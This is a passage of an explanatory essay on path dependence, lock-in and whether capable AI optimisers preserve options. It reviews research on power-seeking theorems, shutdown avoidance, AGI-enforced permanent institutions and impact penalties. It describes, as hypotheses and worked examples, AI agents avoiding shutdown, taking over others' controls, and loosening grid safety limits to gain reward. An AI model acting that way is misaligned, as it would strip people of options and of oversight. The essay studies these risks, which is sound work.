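Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored pairs of responses for similarity, with 1 meaning practically identical. Responses from one model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models produced exactly the same motto for a social media page, and most responses to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

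Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores were not compared with a fair baseline. Jiang and colleagues took their reference range of 0.1 to 0.2 from responses to unrelated requests. Two responses to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of them above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, so the effect is real but smaller than the original comparison suggested.

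The comparison of time to a river appeared in 90% of the original responses that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined and in 80% of a new set from 15 other models. People also make this comparison, and nobody has yet collected a matched set of human answers, so it is unclear whether the models are less varied than the people they might replace.

The models could still produce less common ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request, for example by asking for something other than what most models would write, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. Rewording a request may bring out an idea that a model rarely offers, but it may not be enough for a planner who needs an idea that all the models have missed.

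### Toyota's slower way of choosing a design

Engineers designing a car face a similar choice. They can pick one promising design early and keep improving it, or develop several and eliminate them gradually. The traditional advice, according to Ford and Sobek's *Modeling Real Options to Switch Among Alternatives in Product Development* (2003), is to pick the final design as quickly as possible. This works well if the first choice is sound, but *Toyota's Principles of Set-Based Concurrent Engineering* warns that improving a design from the wrong starting point can take a long time and still end in a poor result.

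Ward, Liker and colleagues reported in *The Second Toyota Paradox* (1995) that Toyota took the slower approach. Its designers worked with sets of alternatives, narrowed them gradually and explored numerous prototypes. They delayed decisions and gave suppliers only partial information in the meantime. The paradox was that this process looked extraordinarily cumbersome but seemed to produce better cars faster and more cheaply.

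Keeping several designs open means working on some that never reach the road. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how expensive a late failure is. Suppose each design has a 30% chance of failing a late test, a restart costs 10, and carrying an extra design costs 1. With one design, the expected cost of a restart is 3. With two whose failures are independent, a restart is needed only if both fail, so the expected total is 1 + 0.09 × 10 = 1.9. A third design raises the total to about 2.3, so two is the best number. The second design helps only if it doesn't share the flaw that would make the first fail. Otherwise, it adds 1 to the cost without preventing a restart.

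Ward and colleagues based their account on case studies and interviews, and found the practice at Toyota but not at other Japanese or American carmakers. In a recollection published by the Lean Enterprise Institute, a co-author says the researchers had the theory before they visited Toyota, which raises the risk that they saw what they hoped to see. But engineers at Nissan hadn't recognised the idea, and a Toyota general manager drew the process on a board himself, apparently without having understood the researchers' explanation of it.

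The interviews are therefore fairly good evidence that Toyota worked this way, but much weaker evidence that this is why it developed cars faster, because Toyota differed from its rivals in other ways, such as its just-in-time production. Ford and Sobek later built a simulation to see whether the value of switching between designs could explain the advantage. A simulation can show that the explanation is possible, but to separate this practice from the rest of Toyota's methods, researchers would need to compare similar projects that differ mainly in how many designs they carry forward.

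## How does carrying out one plan close off the others?

While the dam is only a plan, the region can still choose to build the weir instead. Once work on the dam begins, alternatives can disappear without anyone deciding against them. The dam uses money, concrete and land that other plans would have needed. Farms and factories come to rely on its water and power, which makes switching to another plan less attractive every year. The agency that runs the dam may also resist attempts to remove it.

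### What happens to the things an objective leaves out?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied how the things people value compete for resources. In their model, a person relies on a robot (their word for any AI agent) to improve the world. The person values L attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only J of them (J < L). All the attributes draw on the same limited resources. The robot raises its objective step by step as far as those resources allow.

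Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources for something in its objective and score higher, so the process would not have settled. The missing attributes hold resources that the robot can use elsewhere, so it lowers them even though its objective doesn't directly reward doing so.

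Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The objective includes only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure. With invented starting values, the robot's progress might look like this:

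| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Robot's objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part of the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further on | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The incomplete objective is a good guide at first, because the robot adds 8 to it and takes only 4 from everything else. But the last step adds only 0.14 to the objective and takes 2 from everything else.

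The damage here is limited, since diversity and well-being fall only to zero. The second theorem gives conditions under which the total value can fall without limit. The conditions are that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough. Drinking water meets this last condition much more easily than the view from a road.

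One of the strong assumptions is that more of any attribute always uses up more of the resources, which rules out useful by-products. In reality, a hydroelectric dam may protect a town from floods even if its planners never thought about floods.

This result also depends on the robot pursuing a fixed objective to the limit. If the robot instead holds constant the attributes missing from its objective, every gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain, but it needs to know which attributes those are. People can also keep updating the objective to cover whatever matters most at the moment. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. Such slow change may be hard to arrange. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade,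 which would leave people much less time to notice an omission.

The harm in the model is reversible. The robot can reach any state the resources allow, whatever it did before, so a corrected objective could restore the lost diversity and well-being. Competition for resources closes off an option only if the resource is gone for good, or if people can't rebuild what it supported. A platform can quickly go back to varied recommendations, but it may not be able to bring back a community whose members have left.

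### How much would a safe objective have to contain?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment very well and judges its plans only by their outcomes. In one example, it maintains the software for a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and puts the whole grid at risk of a blackout. An agent acting at random would probably do no serious harm, because getting a change accepted takes skill.

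They prove a lower bound on how much information the objective must carry about people's real preferences if the results are to be safe:

information ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures the gap between the lowest acceptable result and the result of optimising an arbitrary objective. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin flips whose chances of heads are those two values.

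Suppose the lowest acceptable result is 0.5, an arbitrary objective leads to about 0.01, and p is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits, and the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits. That is under 300 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger amounts, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes and a safe objective might need millions or billions of them. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and it would reach terabytes only if they were extraordinarily rare. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the others. An extended version allows perfect generalisation within groups of outcomes, but none between them.

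The bound therefore gives a reason to worry about very capable agents with fixed objectives, but it doesn't show that a safe objective is unattainable. The same paper also shows that even an objective with very little information can improve on doing nothing, if something keeps the agent close enough to a harmless starting policy. The proof shows that a suitable limit exists, but not where to set it. This result fits the platform example, where the total value was highest partway through.

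### When early choices make the alternatives less attractive

An alternative can also remain physically possible but lose its appeal because so many people have chosen something else. Arthur (1983) modelled this in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and the model became well known through a version he published in 1989.

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters are equally likely to be R-types, who naturally prefer A, or S-types, who naturally prefer B. They arrive one at a time, in an order that an observer can't predict. Each has to choose on arrival, because their old machine has worn out, and then keeps the one they chose.

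The payoff has a fixed part, which reflects the adopter's own preference, and a part that grows with the number of earlier adopters, n_A or n_B. The second part might grow because manufacturers learn from experience, or because equipment is more useful when other people have the same kind.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

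An S-type gives up B when A's payoff is higher, which happens when

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s

Suppose S-types prefer B by 5 units and each earlier adopter of an option adds 0.1 to its value. S-types then switch to A once it leads by more than 5 / 0.1 = 50 adopters. If the figures for R-types are the mirror image, they switch to B once it leads by more than 50.

A's lead goes up by one whenever an R-type arrives and down by one whenever an S-type arrives, like a running count of coin tosses, until it eventually crosses one of the two thresholds. Everyone who arrives after that chooses the leader, so its lead can only grow.

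With these figures, it takes about 2,600 adopters on average to reach a threshold. The totals at that point might be 1,326 for A and 1,275 for B, so a market can look almost evenly divided when the outcome is settled. If R-types preferred A by 10 instead of 5, B would need a lead of more than 100 to win them over, and A would win about two times in three. An observer who knew all the preferences and payoffs still couldn't predict which technology would win.

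The result depends on increasing returns. Arthur's example of diminishing returns is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. If each new adopter lowers a technology's payoff, people switch to whichever technology is behind, and in the symmetrical case the market ends up evenly split whatever order people arrive in. Both technologies can also survive if the gains from adoption eventually level off.

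After A has crossed the threshold, reopening the choice keeps getting more expensive. A subsidy of just over 1 would persuade the next S-type to choose B when A leads by 60, but it would take more than 95 when A leads by 1,000. A government can therefore keep both technologies available fairly cheaply if it acts early, although that is when it knows least about which one is better.

### Do inferior technologies really persist?

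In the model above, each technology suits half the adopters, so neither outcome is clearly a mistake. Arthur also considered a case in which everyone ends up worse off, and the economic historian Puffert illustrates it with figures in *Path Dependence*. Technology A has a payoff of 10 plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter, while B has a payoff of 4 plus 0.3 for every earlier adopter. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. After 90 adoptions, A's payoff is 19, but B's would have been 31 if everyone had chosen it.

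The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that this leaves out people who can foresee the outcome and profit by preventing it. A company that owned B could pay the first 20 adopters a total of 63 to choose B over A. B would then be at least as good as A without a subsidy, and the company could recover the 63 from the next 21 adopters by raising its price. If no such scheme would be profitable, they argued, then the apparently inferior technology is the best one available once the costs of changing are included.

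Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) also concluded that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes had no empirical support in private markets, though they said less was known outside markets. The most famous claim concerns QWERTY, the standard keyboard layout. Arthur cited a report that the rival Dvorak layout was 35% faster. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind the strongest claims for Dvorak were dubious, and pointed to ergonomic studies that put its advantage at no more than 2% to 6%. Such a small gain might never cover the cost of retraining typists.

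Puffert replies that the important cases involve imperfect foresight. In the example, adopters and manufacturers may wrongly expect A to stay ahead, and then nobody sees a reason to sponsor B. The historian Paul David had already warned that a market can settle before anyone knows what the alternatives would have yielded. David explained QWERTY's early success by noting that typing schools taught touch-typing on QWERTY first, so offices bought the machines that trained typists could use. Puffert adds that the critics never answered this explanation.

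Railway gauge is a better example of history's influence. George Stephenson took the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, and over half of the world's railway routes now use it. According to Puffert, most engineers have favoured a broader gauge. New lines nearly always used the same gauge as neighbouring lines so that trains could run straight through. The example shows that an early choice can outlast all the original equipment, but it doesn't tell us how much better a broader gauge would have been.

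The QWERTY evidence supports the critics' doubt that markets often pass up large, obvious gains. But a planner worried about losing options also has to consider gains that nobody could foresee. If B unforeseeably turned out better, Liebowitz and Margolis wouldn't call the result a market failure, but switching to B would be just as hard. Increasing returns are most dangerous when a choice spreads faster than people can learn its effects.

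Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, applies the idea to people who hand work to AI without checking the results. This may be sensible for each person, but standards of evidence decline for everyone. The analysis is theoretical. It treats such states as stable only until conditions change enough, so shared rules about checking could still move people out of them.

### Could an institution keep its plan for millions of years?

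A railway gauge lasts without enforcement because each railway has its own reasons to keep it. A plan can also last because a government, a company or an AI system stops others from changing it. So far, such control has always been temporary. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to keep control for millions of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They focus on whether this would be feasible and say little about whether anyone would do it.

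The argument starts from the premise that an institution could preserve its goal without losing any detail. Written rules leave gaps, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think of a new technology. With AGI, an institution could store whole minds that understand the goal and ask them about new cases. Computers can also correct copying errors by comparing several copies and keeping the version most of them share. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of damage between checks, independently of the others. With three copies, damage affects a majority about three times in 10,000, and with five copies about once in 100,000. Storing the copies far apart protects them from events that would damage several at once.

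The next premise is that AI systems would carry out the goal faithfully. This requires solving the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution seeking stability would only need to solve an easier version. Systems of human ability would be enough, their goals could differ slightly from the original one, and an institution without serious rivals could test them for as long as it liked.

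Even well-aligned systems might drift, because they must keep learning. Human values seem to be mixed up with many other habits of thought, and if the same is true of AI, new experience could change its goals. The proposed safeguards are to reset working systems often and to let several copies with different experiences vote. For hard cases, the institution could also ask a fresh copy of the original system for its judgement.

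Voting removes drift only if the drift is random. If the same argument misleads every copy, the majority will be wrong too, just as several AI models with the same blind spot would all overlook the weir. Someone also has to tell a fresh copy about the case, and its judgement may depend on how they summarise the facts. Finnveden and colleagues recognise both problems. They suggest that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its systems away from troublesome questions, and in the extreme case halt philosophy and technology altogether. But a civilisation that stopped too early would be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

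The last premise is that the institution could survive disasters and rivals. It could spread its systems and supplies around the world and keep energy sources that don't need sunlight, in case an asteroid or a volcano filled the sky with dust. It could also watch human and AI opponents closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up an equally powerful institution or leaving for space. Finnveden and colleagues make an exception for alien civilisations and are unsure whether a cyberattack could bring down a highly centralised world.

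They consider the premises about preservation and survival solid and the one about faithful execution less certain. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. If the chance of a fatal drift is 1 in 10,000 per century, the goal has only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. To raise that to 90%, the chance of a fatal drift has to be about 1 in 100,000 per century. Nobody has run such a system for even one century.

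The survival premise is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution could stay in power, and that the world's major powers could set one up if most of them agreed, but they don't show that this is likely.

### Lock-in escape velocity

In the essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill argues more broadly that seven developments could make early choices last. Some would give people more control over the future by letting them set up AGI-run institutions, live indefinitely, choose the values of the beings who come after them, or make their own beliefs impossible to change. For example, a dictator who didn't age could fill the army and the police with copies of himself.

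The other developments would remove sources of disruption. Once people have invented everything important, no new technology can upset the existing order. One country or alliance might become too powerful for anyone to challenge, or defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody could take anyone else's territory.

Even if civilisation has always been in flux, past change doesn't guarantee future change, so the effects of today's choices may not fade. MacAskill gives the example of a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in one slot. Whether history has anything like the friction that stops the wheel depends on the seven developments, most of which don't exist yet. MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that some of them will arrive this century.

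MacAskill also argues that rulers wouldn't need all this technology at the start. Suppose a world government is very likely to hold power for 10 years. It could use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those to secure 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the means to hold power permanently.

The government's chance of lasting depends heavily on whether each period is twice as long as the one before. Suppose it has a 10% chance of losing power in each period. If every period lasts 10 years, its chance of surviving for 1,000 years is about 1 in 38,000. If the first period lasts 10 years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, 17 periods cover 1.3 million years, and its chance of surviving them all is about 17%. If the risk also halves each period, starting at 10%, its chance of lasting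 for ever is about 81%.

The Forethought essay's argument therefore requires each period of control to lead to a longer one at no greater risk. Past rulers have generally failed to achieve this. Finnveden and colleagues mention Nazi Germany, whose "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years because other countries defeated it. A world government would have no foreign enemies, but it could still split or make mistakes, and a longer period gives it more time to do both. New technology would have to reduce those dangers as fast as the periods grew.

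### Would competition keep the future changing?

The strongest doubts about whether the future could become fixed concern a world with several lasting powers. A reader commenting on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay, asks what would happen if many immortal rulers or AI institutions had conflicting values. They might fight until one destroyed another, and some might create successors with new values. The future would then be no more fixed than the evolution of life on Earth. The economist Robin Hanson has similarly described space settlement as involving a great deal of variation and selection among the settlers.

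MacAskill's essay describes two ways several powers could still freeze their positions. They could sign treaties and build AI systems to enforce them on both sides. Or, if defence is much easier than attack, each could keep whatever it held at the start. He thinks this could happen with star systems, so the first division of space would shape everything afterwards. But he notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone found a way round them. A permanent balance requires defence to keep its advantage through every later invention.

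One power can also outgrow another without fighting. Suppose two start equal, but one grows by 2% a year and the other by 1%. After 500 years, the faster one is nearly 140 times as large and holds over 99% of their combined total. This could continue as long as there were unclaimed resources to grow into.

Growth of this kind changes which values prevail only if some values are linked to faster growth. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that this link could disappear, because an AI system might be equally good at gathering resources whatever it wanted them for. That seems doubtful for values that limit how much it gathers. A power that leaves half its land wild, or spends its income on its people now, will usually grow more slowly than one that saves and builds everywhere.

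The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that early choices would fix the future in detail, at least while there is still room to expand. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants to keep options open, because a world of rival powers might go on changing for thousands of years while competition steadily removed every way of life that slowed growth, including some that most people would have preferred.

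## Would a capable optimiser keep options open, and for whom?

Perhaps capable systems will keep options open without being told to. Money, information and spare time help with almost any goal, so an agent that plans well should protect them. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a version of this argument to warn that very capable agents with quite different goals would pursue the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, which is different from a system settling on one plan. Later work added keeping options open to these means. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls this "optionality" and defines it as getting into, and staying in, positions that leave more possible goals within reach later.

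On this argument, a very capable planner would hesitate to take a step as hard to undo as flooding the valley, whatever its goal.

### Counting the goals that favour each choice

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and each action leads to a next state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning each state a number. An optimal policy maximises the expected total reward, discounted by a factor of γ per step.

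They define the POWER of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, V* is the total discounted reward that the best policy for R would earn from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the reward of the state it is already in. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

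Suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads to a single end state, where the agent stays for ever. Right leads to a junction with paths to three other end states. Every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The left end state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number, and the junction has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the largest of three. With n end states to choose from, POWER is n/(n + 1).

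For a very patient agent, almost all the reward comes from the end state. Each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, so going right is optimal for three quarters of goals. A less patient agent gives more weight to the reward at the junction, which is no better on average than the left end state. The share of goals that favour going right is 1/2 + γ/4, which falls to nearly half for a very impatient agent.

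The three-quarters figure doesn't depend on how the rewards are distributed. Any four different numbers, say 9, 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. Of these, 6 put the largest number on the left and 18 put it on the right. Any goal that favours the left can be turned into one that favours the right in three ways, by swapping the left state's reward with that of any one of the other three states.

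Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this symmetry argument for environments where one region contains a copy of another. Among all the rearrangements of a goal, at least as many favour the larger region as the smaller one. They apply this mainly to shutdown. If being switched off is a single state that the agent can never leave, and several other lasting states are available, most goals make it optimal for a very patient agent to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, touching a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach.

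An action that leads to a state with higher POWER isn't always optimal for more goals. In one example, one direction leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of goals because it is a detour for the rest.

### Does the agent value the options it keeps?

An agent whose favourite end state is on the right goes to the junction, walks to that state and stays there. It would do the same if the other two end states on the right did not exist, so it gains nothing from them. The figure of three quarters reflects an observer's uncertainty about the agent's goal, not anything the agent wants.

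An agent that had to choose a direction before learning its own reward function would value the options. It would expect 0.75 per step from going right and 0.5 from going left, so it would give up as much as 0.25 per step to reach the junction. It is in the same position as the valley planner waiting for the survey. An agent that already knows its goal and how the world works has nothing left to learn, so its quasi-option value is zero.

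In a blog post about the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner compares agents to consumers, who earn money in order to spend it. Agents likewise usually end up using their POWER. Suppose the agent at the fork can also stay where it is, and the starting point has its own random reward. Staying there for ever would keep all four end states within reach, but for a very patient agent this is optimal only if the starting point has the highest reward of the five, which is true for one goal in five. For the other four in five, the agent gives up its options and settles in a single end state.

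The reassuring argument doesn't account for a planner that keeps its options open only for as long as it needs them. A planner that is certain it wants electricity might carefully keep its budget, permits and suppliers available, and then use them to flood the valley.

### Whose options does the agent protect?

POWER measures only what the agent can achieve, so an action that raises it can reduce what everyone else can achieve. For example, a river might have four sluice gates that divide the water between farms, factories and marshes. Each gate can be open or shut, so there are 16 possible patterns. An AI system that runs the water authority controls two gates, and two towns control one each. The authority then takes over the towns' gates. The table shows how many patterns each party can choose from if the others leave their gates alone. It also shows the POWER this gives each party, assuming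 that they choose one pattern permanently and that each pattern's reward is random.

| | Authority | Each town |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns available before | 4 | 2 |
| Patterns available after | 16 | 1 |
| POWER before | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| POWER after | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The takeover does no physical damage, and all 16 patterns are still possible. But the towns can no longer choose any of them, and if the authority can permanently stop the towns from taking back the gates, this is lock-in, much like that of a permanent institution. An optimiser could therefore be very good at preserving options and still leave other people with none.

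No one has proved that capable agents would generally behave like this. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies for patient agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents", but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes it away from others.

One agent's gain in power doesn't always reduce the power of others. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has complete control over the pizza at the same time. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. If the authority set the gates however the towns asked, the towns might lose little from the takeover. Designers can also penalise an agent for reducing what others can do, but the pursuit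 of POWER doesn't include such a penalty.

### How strong is the bias towards later choices?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines what decision theory predicts about Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires nobody knows. He grants for the sake of argument that her desires are as if drawn at random. No outcome is expected to suit her better than any other, and knowing how much she values one outcome tells us nothing about how much she values the others.

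If Sia's desires are random, she is equally likely to prefer either act in a single choice between two. A bias appears when she makes a series of choices. Suppose she is offered a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when she takes one. She is equally likely to prefer either of any two prizes, but four of the five plans begin with waiting, so she has an 80% chance of waiting on the first day. Gallow therefore concedes that an agent with random desires favours choices that allow more choices later.

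Gallow also finds biases towards keeping Sia's present desires and towards leaving less to chance. The bias against chance can work against the bias towards keeping options open. A gamble's expected value is an average over several outcomes, and averages are seldom extreme, so a gamble is less likely than a certain prize to be the best option. For example, Sia might be able to take one certain prize now or wait and choose between two others. If her values follow a normal distribution, she waits 67% of the time when the later prizes are certain, but only 57% when each is a gamble with ten equally likely outcomes. In a discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

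He denies that the bias towards later choices amounts to a drive for survival or resources. In one of his examples, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice again. More plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so a Sia who picks one plan at the start and sticks to it will probably play. Getting rid of humanity might leave her with fewer choices, because other agents tend to create decisions for her to make.

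Even a real bias may be small. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to choose 500,000,000.

An agent's bias towards keeping its desires matters most for other people's options, because an agent that protects its goal may prevent them from correcting that goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes even this bias, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

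### Can adding trivial options change the count?

All these counts assume that each outcome is a separate draw. If the three end states on the right are nearly identical, say three reservoirs with boathouses of different colours, most agents will value them about equally. The right then offers little more than one option, and the share of goals that favour it falls from three quarters towards a half.

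Thorstad (2026) turns this into a dilemma in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does something like count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. With ten Dreamland states on the left and three ordinary states on the right, the symmetry argument now favours the left for ten thirteenths of goals, or about 77%.

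If the number of states is a good guide to behaviour, designers have an easy way to make agents accept something very like being switched off. If it isn't, because a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then the number of states was always weak evidence that agents would avoid shutdown. The second answer is more plausible, since drawing up forty slightly different reservoirs doesn't give a planner a reason to flood the valley.

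### When is power worth having for any goal?

Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim that Gallow and Thorstad criticise. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that it can bring about. He considers an agent with a random goal, which can be anything except complete indifference, and assumes that rearranging a goal's values among the outcomes gives an equally likely goal.

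If one path offers every lottery that another offers, plus some new ones, this agent is more likely to take the first path. If the first path improves on the second in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to take it.

The result is weaker when the larger set contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Although only the lower path offers a choice, an agent with random preferences is equally likely to take either path, because it goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2.

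Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that in such cases no measure of power can rank every pair of situations in a way that predicts what random agents will do. An example with four possible outcomes shows why. One path lets the agent rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, which leaves a sixth for each of the rest. The table shows what each path is worth to an agent that likes three of the outcomes and to an agent that likes only one, counting a liked outcome as 1 and any other as 0.

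| | Likes three outcomes | Likes one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Favour one outcome | 0.83 | 0.50 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst case, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best case. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent it is can't tell which path gives the agent more useful power.

An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it could gain nearly complete control, because being able to bring about any outcome is at least as good as any other position, whatever the agent's goal. If the agent values outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1 and its favourite is worth 1, complete control is also worth 1. If leaving things as they are is worth 0.6 and a failed attempt to take control is worth 0, the agent does better to try whenever its chance of success is above 60%. If leaving things as they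 are is worth 0.95, it does better to try only when that chance is above 95%.

Tarsney accepts that instrumental convergence may predict little in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for absolute power and pursuing power is risky. This undermines most of the reassuring argument, because the prediction that an agent will seek more options for itself is most reliable when it could gain control of almost everything, which is also when other people could lose the most.

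### Do the results apply to trained systems?

Real systems are not optimal, and their goals come from training. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, addressed the first point by showing that the tendency doesn't require optimal choices. The decision-maker only needs to be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its goal or some other setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. When there are more ways to redirect it towards the larger set than away from it, most settings favour the larger set.

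*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses the training process. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so its training was consistent with two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent's goal is chosen at random from all the goals that fit what happened in training. They then place the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. If carrying on gives it access to n states that it can keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%. The proof uses the same kind of swap as before. Training never reached these states, so exchanging their rewards doesn't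 conflict with anything that happened in training.

The theorem also requires that the agent learns a goal at all, that it is patient enough, and that it can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Krakovna and Kramar list these as simplifying assumptions for later work to relax. The random draw is the most doubtful of the theorem's assumptions.

Thorstad illustrates the difficulty with the example of a man who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. If the values were swapped, he would rob her, so half of the ways to assign these values to his options favour crime. If he could also blackmail or murder her, three quarters would. But the extra options don't make him more dangerous, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, and training doesn't assign a system's values at random either.

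This is a good reason not to read 75% or 90% as the probability that a real system will seek power, but it doesn't show that training produces good goals. Thorstad reports that GPT-4o, asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model could recognise the problem when asked, but it is weaker evidence of how a model would act during a long task. Thorstad also expects broader training to leave less room for mistakes like the one in CoinRun. That is plausible for situations that resemble the training, but less so for the unfamiliar ones that Krakovna and Kramar had in mind.

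Turner has become more doubtful. In 2023 he added a note to his blog post saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because the post gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. In his view, a trained agent does not aim for reward. *The Veto Variable*, which builds on instrumental convergence, also concedes that the size of the bias is an open question. A trained planner might leave the valley dry because it had learned to value people's later choices, or flood it because it had learned to value full reservoirs. Counting possible goals can't show which of these it learned.

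## Can an optimiser be designed to leave options open for others?

Designers can try to build in respect for other people's choices rather than hope that training produces it. Researchers have proposed four main ways to do this: penalise the system for actions that make options unavailable, keep it uncertain about its goal, limit how hard it optimises, or give it the goal of expanding people's choices. Most of this work dates from 2015 to 2021, but the main papers on expanding people's choices appeared in 2025 and 2026.

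A designer who knew everything people value could write it into the optimiser's goal. These proposals are meant for designers who know much less, so it matters how much each one assumes.

### Charging for what becomes unreachable

Suppose a robot earns a reward for reaching the far end of a corridor. A vase stands on the shortest route, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the vase survives. Walking through the vase saves time worth 0.1 in reward, so the robot breaks it.

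An impact penalty discourages this without mentioning vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general charge from the reward for the task:

total reward = r − β × d

Here r is the task reward, β is the weight of the penalty, and d measures how much the robot has put out of reach compared with a baseline state of the world. For now, the baseline is the state that would have followed if the robot had done nothing for one step.

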